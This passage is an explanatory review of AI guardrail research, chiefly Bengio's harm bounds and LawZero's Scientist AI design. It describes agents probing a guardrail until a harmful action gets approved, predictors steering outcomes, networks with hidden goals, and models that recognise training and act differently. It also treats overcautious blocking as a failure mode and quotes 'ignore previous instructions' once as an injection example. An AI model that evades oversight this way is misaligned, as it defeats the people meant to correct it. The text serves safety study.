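All the bounds assume that the true theory is among the candidates, so they guarantee nothing under misspecification. A forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, calls this circular because, to know that the guarantee applies, we would have to check that the system can model the world well enough to predict harm, which is most of the original safety problem.

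Cohen and Hutter point out that the set of all computable world models is countable, so in theory a learner could consider every one of them, and nobody would need to check whether the true one was included. However, the true theory would then have a tiny prior, so $\alpha$ would have to be tiny too, and almost any strange theory could block an action. A longer list of candidates therefore makes excessive caution more likely. A real system would also use a neural network to approximate the posterior, and the approximation could still miss the true theory.

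Bengio and colleagues hope to replace complete theories of the world with partial ones. A partial theory might cover only who uses the database, and a bound based on it wouldn't require a correct model of everything else. Nobody has proved such a bound yet. The rule can also work by luck when every theory is false, as long as one on the shortlist assigns a high enough probability to harm.

Another approach avoids theories altogether. *CORA* (2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate mobile apps. It gives each action a risk score and uses labelled past examples to choose the highest score it will allow. With a limit of 1%, at most 1% of proposed actions should on average be both harmful and carried out, however inaccurate the scores are. With $n$ examples, the method requires

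$$\frac{\text{harmful examples allowed} + 1}{n + 1} \le 0.01$$

so it blocks everything until it has at least 99 examples. A limit of one in a million would take 999,999. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) mentions the same danger for a related method, which can end up with a threshold that blocks every action. These guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the old ones, so they fail under distribution shift. The shortlist rule's guarantee survives distribution shift if one of its theories describes the shift correctly.

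### Blocking nearly everything

The pessimistic agent shows why excessive caution is hard to avoid. Suppose one theory is true, and another is identical except that it predicts a disaster the first time anybody deletes a database of this kind. Until somebody does so, both theories fit the data equally well. If the disaster theory starts out a thousandth as probable as the true one, that ratio will not change however much other data arrives. With $\alpha$ at 0.0005, the disaster theory may stay on the shortlist forever, and the agent would then never delete the database. The agent may reject beneficial actions that nobody has tried for the same reason, such as giving the first dose of a new medicine.

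Evidence can reduce this caution. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent's assistant that learns which restaurants suit three fussy clients. It considered 531,441 theories about the travel agent's choices, with an $\alpha$ of only $10^{-14}$. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,000 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help an average of about 487 times. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The assistant could become confident because every choice the travel agent made was evidence about the theories. A theory that predicts disaster is much harder to rule out, since only the forbidden action would provide evidence against it.

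Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor to show the system which actions are harmless. If a trusted person deletes such a database and nothing bad happens, the system can reject the theory that predicted disaster. This works only for actions that someone else is able and willing to try first, so it would help least with an AI that proposes actions beyond human ability.

*CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) describes a check on the tool calls of language agents, such as adding an index to a database. The check estimates an action's effect under each candidate causal graph and allows the action only if the effect is probably beneficial under all of them. If the records aren't enough to decide, and the action uses few resources and is reversible, the check recommends an experiment. In 1,890 simulated cases it allowed no harmful actions, and when hidden causes made the records misleading, it still achieved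 81% of the benefit that perfect knowledge would have given. But Rovai gave it only one candidate graph per case and simulated ideal experiments. The results therefore show the value of checking causal assumptions, but they don't show how many fewer actions the check would allow if each had to pass under several graphs.

A simple limit on harm also does not account for the harm of doing nothing. The later Scientist AI guardrail of Bengio and colleagues compares the risk of an action with the risk of abstaining. The threshold for this comparison is also called $\alpha$ but is a different quantity.

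### What counts as harm

Every theory has to assign a probability to "harm", so somebody has to define it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out that people disagree about borderline cases, and that a measurable substitute can stop working once an AI optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. For example, complaints may be a good measure of harm until an agent learns to reduce them by hiding the complaint form. They add that it can be easier to define safety for a whole system than for its parts. We can say what it means for a car to avoid collisions without defining precisely what its cameras should count as a pedestrian.

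Bengio would have people describe the harms they care about in ordinary language, perhaps through a democratic process or with documents such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He prefers this to having people label examples of harm, because a system could too easily fit the labels without learning the concept. The AI would then consider every interpretation of the description that is plausible given human culture. This protects against settling on one wrong interpretation, but it makes the guardrail even more cautious. If closing a factory counts as major harm under only one of the plausible interpretations, the guardrail blocks the closure. More data may not help, because two interpretations of a word can predict exactly the same observations.

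### When the record is wrong

A learner finds out about harm from records, which can be wrong. Suppose a care home's computer system learns about falls from forms that staff fill in. One theory defines "harm" as a resident falling, and another defines it as a form reporting a fall. As long as staff report every fall, the two theories make the same predictions, so their relative probability doesn't change.

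Suppose the system takes an action that stops the forms from arriving. A resident falls, and the record shows no harm. If such a record had a 1% chance under the theory about real falls and a 100% chance under the theory about forms, this one case divides the odds in favour of real falls by 100. The evidence will keep favouring the wrong theory for as long as the forms are missing.

Bengio and colleagues partly answer this. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both theories will very probably be on the shortlist while the record is accurate. If tampering with the forms is also a harm under the theory about real falls, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper, provided it recognises the attempt. Once the record is no longer accurate, the data no longer come from the theory that the guarantee treats as true, so the bound doesn't apply.

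### An agent that looks for mistakes

The proofs use exact posteriors, but a real guardrail would estimate them with a neural network. Even if the network rarely makes mistakes, an agent that proposes many actions can get a harmful one approved. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in a thousand, independently of the others, an agent that tries 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. An agent that has learned which harmful actions the guardrail tends to approve would need far fewer attempts.

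Taking the highest estimate on a shortlist doesn't solve this, because one network would probably produce all the estimates, and an unusual input could lower them all at once. If the errors were independent across theories, the highest estimate would usually be too high, which would at least be safe.

Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and ask how to correct conservatively for the network's errors. Adding a safety margin to every estimate would help against ordinary inaccuracy, but it would also block more harmless actions. It would help much less against an agent that searches for inputs where the error exceeds the margin. The exploding bandit provides no evidence on this, because its guardrails calculated the posterior exactly and its agent didn't try to deceive them. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI doesn't cover adversarial queries either.

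## Scientist AI: a predictor trained towards the posterior

A guardrail needs accurate probabilities of harm to work well. Scientist AI is Bengio's design for a system that would supply those probabilities without having goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025, is developing it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the first full description of Scientist AI, divides the system into two parts. A *world model* generates causal theories in proportion to their posterior probability. An *inference machine*, a neural network, takes a question and returns the probability of an answer, averaged over the theories. The world model would generate much of the network's training data as artificial examples.

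The 2025 paper splits agency into intelligence, the ability to act, and *goal-directedness*, which means preferring one outcome to another when nothing else distinguishes them. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained to give a certain class double weight also has a preference, unlike one that learns only to match its data. The plan is to keep the intelligence, limit the ability to act and remove the goals.

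*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, keeps this plan but divides the work differently. Causal theories still define the correct answers, but no component has to list the theories. The *Predictor* estimates posterior probabilities directly, and an *Explainer* proposes a few statements that may help answer a particular question. Ordinary program code, called the *scaffold*, sends questions to the Predictor and selects which answers to release.

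### One disputed claim

The pipeline begins with *epistemic contextualisation*, which rewrites the training text. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems become factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that somebody said something at a certain time and place. This turns even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, into a claim that can be true or false, such as that Bengio said "Hello!".

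Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's FAQ, which states that things fall because the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model trained on the FAQ learns to produce similar sentences. The Scientist AI pipeline records only that the claim appeared in the FAQ in 2025, which is true whether or not the Earth is accelerating.

Every statement then becomes a variable that is either true or false. "The FAQ made this claim in 2025" is an observed variable, while "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is a latent variable whose probability the Predictor has to estimate.

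The target of that estimate is a posterior over causal models, each of which is a computer program that can give the equation for any variable. In an example with invented numbers, the upward-acceleration theory starts at 50%. The Society would be 95% likely to assert the theory if it were true and 90% likely if it were false, so the FAQ raises the theory's probability only to 51%. The data also include a direct measurement showing that gravity is about half a percent stronger at the poles than at the equator. If that result had a one-in-a-million chance under a disc accelerating as one piece and a 90% chance under the rival theory, the probability of the upward-acceleration theory would fall to about one in a million.

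A special rule about latitude could rescue the theory, but Bengio's description-length prior favours short programs. Under that prior, adding a rule that takes 20 bits to write makes the theory about a million times less probable.

The Predictor can answer directly or with help from the Explainer. Suppose the question is whether next year's FAQ will repeat the claim. The Explainer might propose the latent statement "the Society's editors ignore measurements". If the Predictor assigns this statement a 90% probability, and assigns the claim a 98% probability of reappearing if the statement is true and 40% if it is false, the answer is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40%, or about 92%. In practice, the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. It can also show the user the statements it used.

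So the Predictor can be nearly certain both that the Society will repeat the claim and that the claim is false. These two questions are worded differently, and contextualisation is meant to keep them apart. However, Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting step must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. Sorting the world's text this way without many mistakes is a large part of the unfinished work.

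The design also assumes that every future variable has the same mechanism as some past one, for example that the laws of physics will be the same tomorrow. This is a strong form of the idea that causal knowledge carries over to new conditions. A new drug fits this assumption if the theory describes the drug as a new input to familiar biology, but the past data may not be enough to determine which of several biological mechanisms is correct.

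### Consequence-invariance

A system can make its predictions come true by changing the world instead of understanding it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then plays badly on purpose.

*Consequence-invariance* is meant to remove any reward for doing this. Nothing in the training process may favour a Predictor because of what happens, or what somebody expects to happen, when people use its answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also excludes saving several versions of the network and keeping the one whose predictions did best after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its answers, and developers can add consequences observed later to the dataset for a new training run.

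A developer might find it hard to keep following this rule for years. If customers prefer one version of the product and the company builds the next version to be similar, consequences have influenced which Predictors exist.

The formal definition uses symmetry. Take any rearrangement $\sigma$ of the possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves the prior probability of every event. Relabelling a Predictor's questions in this way gives another Predictor, $\sigma Q$. Training is consequence-invariant if each step treats the two alike. With $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that one training step turns Predictor $Q$ into Predictor $Q'$, the condition is

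$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

An example in the paper shows the kind of steering that the symmetry excludes. A number $z$ starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. Its chance of moving up equals the probability the Predictor outputs, within limits of 25% and 75%. Any probability between those limits is therefore correct, so checking accuracy can't reveal whether the Predictor is steering.

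Suppose a Predictor steers towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever $z$ is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. The problem looks the same if we swap up and down, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z)$$

If the Predictor outputs 75% at $z = 5$, it must output 25% at $z = -5$. The steering Predictor outputs 75% at both, so it violates the rule. But a Predictor that always steers back towards 0 satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse.

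They prove that the exact posterior has all of these symmetries. A partly trained network almost certainly won't have them, because its errors will be asymmetric, so they impose the condition on the training process. They acknowledge that the formal condition is hard to test from outside, and that its link to the ban on rewarding consequences needs more study.

### Answers that change the outcome

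Even without any steering, a published prediction can affect the event it is about. The 2025 design proposed to avoid this by asking what would happen if the Scientist AI did not exist or had no influence. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who reads the answer knows this premise is false, so the answer describes a different world from the one the reader is in.

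The 2026 design asks about the real world and treats the answer as an intervention. Suppose a founder asks whether her company will succeed, and her investors will see the reply. A high probability is evidence about the company, since a good Predictor tends to give high probabilities to promising firms. It also encourages investors. Setting the answer from outside, written $do(\text{answer} = q)$, isolates the second effect, as ordering students to work less isolated the effect of study time. An answer $q$ is consistent if the Predictor would still give it after taking its effects into account:

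$$q = Q\big(\text{success} \mid do(\text{answer} = q)\big)$$

There may be several consistent answers. In Heitzig's version of the story, predictions of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if announced, and the choice among them affects the founder's future. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold choose, using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as picking the consistent answer with the lowest risk of harm. If no answer is consistent, the scaffold can release the one that comes closest to being consistent.

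Heitzig would remove the choice by having the system report a range. Under a mild assumption, one end of the range is the probability of success if the system says nothing, and the other is the consistent answer that people would reach by asking repeatedly. Suppose the company had a 40% chance without any announcement (an invented figure), and each forecast discouraged investors, lowering the next forecast until the forecasts settled at 10%. The system would then report 10% to 40%. This range leaves out the consistent answers of 80% and 90%. A variant includes all the consistent answers, but its range would be 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help a founder much.

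### Deciding whether to answer

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor two more questions: how likely is a specified harm if the user receives the answer, and how likely is it if the user doesn't? It withholds the answer if the first probability is too far above the second, measured in log-odds:

$$\ln \frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1 - p_{\text{release}}} - \ln \frac{p_{\text{withhold}}}{1 - p_{\text{withhold}}} \ge \alpha$$

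In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives the procedure a 55% chance of working. It also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. The first row below uses that 30%, and the other numbers are invented:

| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in log-odds | Decision at $\alpha$ = 0.1 |
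|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3.75 | Withhold |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 2.30 | Withhold |
| 30% | 32% | 0.09 | Release |

The answer in the last row adds over 200 times as much risk as the answer in the second row, but the rule releases it. Because the guardrail uses log-odds, it is strict about harms that are otherwise very unlikely and lenient about harms that are already likely. The comparison also assumes that staying silent is the cautious choice, which might not be true when the question is about an emergency.

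This guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability of harm, which is an average over theories, whereas Bengio's earlier harm bounds used the worst theory on a shortlist.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and each of 500 answers raises the log-odds of harm by just under that amount, the odds could rise almost 150-fold, turning a one-in-10,000 risk into about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, $A_{\text{safe}}$, for the whole period of use, and leave open how to divide it among individual answers.

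### The safety theorem

A Predictor is *dangerous*, in the paper's sense, if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than $A_{\text{safe}}$, compared with never answering. The exact posterior is the judge of this. The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous at step } t) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

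To define the two factors, sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ describes randomly initialised networks, before any training. It is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any one band. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band. With invented numbers:

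| Loss band | Dangerous share before training | Dangerous share during training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 10 times |
| Low | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 times |

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in 10 million, $C_{\text{bad}}$ is 100, and the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 100,000.

The proof is short. Within every band, the dangerous share before training is at most $R_{\text{shell}}$, and training multiplies it by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$, so the share during training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over all the bands can't exceed this product, however training moves Predictors between bands. The hard part is showing that the product is small. If $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 10 million in this example, the theorem would only bound the probability by 1.

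| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most $C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$ | Proved, if a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists |
| $R_{\text{shell}}$ and $C_{\text{bad}}$ are small | Argued; nobody has measured either |
| The exact posterior is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |
| Training approaches the exact posterior | Assumed |
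| One of the candidate causal models is correct | Assumed |

The paper also gives a simpler result for readers who doubt that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small. With unlimited computing power, the Predictor would match the posterior, so it would be safe if the posterior is safe. This result does not cover the Predictors that training produces before reaching that limit, which are the only ones anyone will be able to use.

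### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small starts from the kind of harm involved. Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many wrong answers, all pointing in the same direction. They imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot. To seriously harm 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 manipulative replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors in a loss band would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share that would make all 10,000 is

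$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper calls the 1% illustrative and says that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the rarity depends heavily on the mistakes being close to independent. One network answers all 10,000 questions, and a single blind spot for slow manipulation could produce all the mistakes. If one Predictor in a million had that blind spot, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least one in a million. The training objective must give some weight to questions about harm, so a large blind spot would raise the loss, but a narrow one might barely change it. The paper's appendix acknowledges more generally that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the relevant errors hardly affect the loss.

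The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training has no signal pointing towards dangerous Predictors, so it could favour them only by accident. But according to the appendix, the logarithm of $C_{\text{bad}}$ should grow roughly in proportion to the number of coordinated errors that the harm requires. For the chatbot, if the constant of proportion were 1, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be as large as $e^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{4{,}343}$. A probability of $10^{-20{,}000}$ multiplied by this factor is still practically zero, but if the probability were one in a million, the argument would give no protection. The safety argument therefore depends above all on whether mistakes about harm are nearly independent, and in neural networks they often aren't.

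Experiments could more easily count against the argument than confirm it. If researchers trained many Predictors, compared those with similar losses and found many dangerous ones, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be too large. Finding none in a few thousand would not show that the true share is one in a billion. Another proposed test is whether features visible to the training process, such as gradients, predict which Predictors are dangerous. If they do, $C_{\text{bad}}$ may be large.

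### Hidden goals and unspoken knowledge

A sufficiently capable network might develop goals without being rewarded for them. Predicting people requires some ability to model how they plan, and a network could use that ability to pursue its own goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still have to give a long series of coordinated wrong answers to do serious harm. Those answers would raise its loss, so training would not favour them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long-running plan harder to carry out.

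This is a reasonable argument against goals that training rewards directly. It is weaker against a network that answers honestly almost all the time and misleads people on a few questions that matter. Such a network would have a very low loss, so the authors have to rely on such networks being rare.

A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. A system may have learned that something is true and still report what a person would say. In the earlier care-home example, the system's network might contain the information that a resident fell, but the system answers "no fall" because no form recorded one. Good calibration on the training records doesn't solve this if those records are forms.

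The Explainer partly addresses this problem because it has to give its reasons as ordinary statements, and the Predictor's probability for each statement affects the final answer. If a rationale sounds plausible but doesn't support the conclusion, the stated probabilities are inconsistent, and the training objective penalises that. An explanation that relied on a hidden schemer would have to mention the schemer, so an auditor could find it.

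Bengio and colleagues accept that this doesn't cover knowledge the network can't put into words. They argue that their theorem doesn't depend on solving this problem, because concealed knowledge is dangerous only if it leads to coordinated wrong answers. That brings the question back to $R_{\text{shell}}$.

### Learning facts from claims

Outside science and mathematics, nearly all the training records will be claims. The Predictor may therefore have had little training on factual questions about subjects like politics or people's motives, which are the questions a guardrail needs answered. The design requires the Explainer to include the statement "X is true" among its latent variables whenever somebody has claimed X. Training must then give that statement a probability even if no record confirms it.

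But what would make "X is true" mean that X is true, and not that experts believe it? Bengio and colleagues expect facts to win because one fact can explain many claims. Suppose ten laboratories report that a compound reduces fever. One theory includes a latent fact with a 50% prior: if the compound works, each laboratory reports an effect with a probability of 80%, and if not, 20%. A second theory has no such fact and gives each report an independent chance of 50%. The likelihoods of ten positive reports are

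$$0.5 \times 0.8^{10} + 0.5 \times 0.2^{10} \approx 0.054 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5^{10} \approx 0.001$$

The theory with the fact fits 55 times better. With a description-length prior, that is enough to pay for nearly six extra bits.

A third theory could explain the ten reports just as well. If the laboratories all copied one influential study, that study would be the reports' shared cause, and the compound might do nothing. Measurements, contradictions between sources and facts about who cited whom would help distinguish these explanations, but they would help least on subjects where everybody relies on the same mistaken source. The paper treats the whole argument as something to test, for example by asking the same question in factual and "somebody claimed" form and comparing the answers.

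### A target that is itself harmful

The theorem compares the Predictor with the exact posterior, so it offers no protection against problems in the posterior itself. A developer could choose a prior or select data so that predictions that match the posterior lead people towards a harmful result. Even without such manipulation, the posterior may underestimate a danger because the data contain too little about it. Bengio and colleagues place both problems outside the scope of their argument.

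Contextualisation reduces the damage from an attacker who plants false text, because a planted document is only evidence that somebody wrote it. Similarly, an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. Both defences fail if the attacker can corrupt the program that rewrites the data, or fake so much of the data that false claims seem well supported.

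More strangely, the theory that best explains the data might include a hidden malicious agent. The proposal's answer is that if the posterior gave such a theory substantial weight, its estimates of harm would rise and the guardrail would withhold more answers. This is reassuring if the theory correctly describes what the agent will do, but a theory could fit the past well and still be wrong about which future answers would help the agent.

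### From a Predictor to an agent

Companies want systems that carry out tasks, but a Predictor only returns probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out how easily somebody could turn a Predictor into an agent. A program could repeatedly query the Predictor about what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answer, and add the results to the next query. The paper treats this as misuse that guardrails and laws must prevent.

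The same loop could also be the basis of a safer agent, with the goal written in readable code and the guardrail checking each action. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the design to agents as a current research direction. People could read such an agent's goal, whereas the goals that today's agents learn through rewards are hidden in a network's weights.

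The safety theorem doesn't cover such an agent, and honest prediction alone would not make it safe. A planner that compares thousands of actions will tend to select those whose risk the Predictor has underestimated, much like an agent that keeps proposing harmful actions until one gets past the guardrail. Training the Predictor on the results of the agent's actions would also break consequence-invariance. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to use search engines and other tools, but only to make the current prediction more accurate.

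### Cost and timing

A safer design will not replace current ones if it is much less capable. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualisation only adds information, so a Predictor could in principle do everything a language model does. To predict the next word of a text, one would ask for the probability that the author's next word was "cat", and do the same for each alternative. They expect this to be possible with the same kind of network, data and computing power as a language model, but have not tested it.

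Using the system could still take a lot of computing power. As an invented example, suppose each estimate averages 20 explanations of five statements each. The network then has to give 20 × 6 = 120 probabilities per estimate. A guarded reply needs three estimates, one for the answer and one for each of the two questions about harm, so it takes 360 probabilities. The system could answer easy questions directly, but careful answers will probably always take more computing power than quick ones.

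The 2025 paper says a guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agents it checks, since a more capable agent could find ways around it. LawZero therefore can't rely on a small, trustworthy model to guard the most powerful systems.

The objection that Scientist AI will come too late is therefore serious. Companies already sell capable agents, and the full design requires training a new kind of model from scratch. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* responds with two parallel plans. In the short term, LawZero would fine-tune an existing leading model to generate hypotheses about what could go wrong, and use it as a guardrail. This could be ready much sooner than a Predictor trained from scratch, but it would start from a model that learned by imitating people, so the main argument that the Predictor would not have hidden goals would not apply to it.

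### What LawZero had built by December 2026

Much of LawZero's published work is still theoretical. In late November 2026, its *Research* page listed one experimental study, which tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it read one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples, they could also learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. One of these, *dropout*, is a common training technique, so a model might be able to use it as a sign that it is in training. This is relevant to hidden goals because a system that can recognise training could behave differently afterwards.

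The page reported no results from a trained Predictor. The page is incomplete, since it omits the July safety paper, so unpublished or unlisted work may exist. That paper also reports no experiments and leaves the testing of its main assumptions to future work. There is no public evidence yet that a Predictor of this kind is more accurate, better calibrated or safer than an ordinary language model.

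LawZero had US$30 million when it launched and more than US$35 million by August 2025, according to *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* gives the starting figure as $40 million, presumably in Canadian dollars. In July 2026, Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI (LawZero, 2026).

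The largest commitment came on September 16, when Canada and Germany promised up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).
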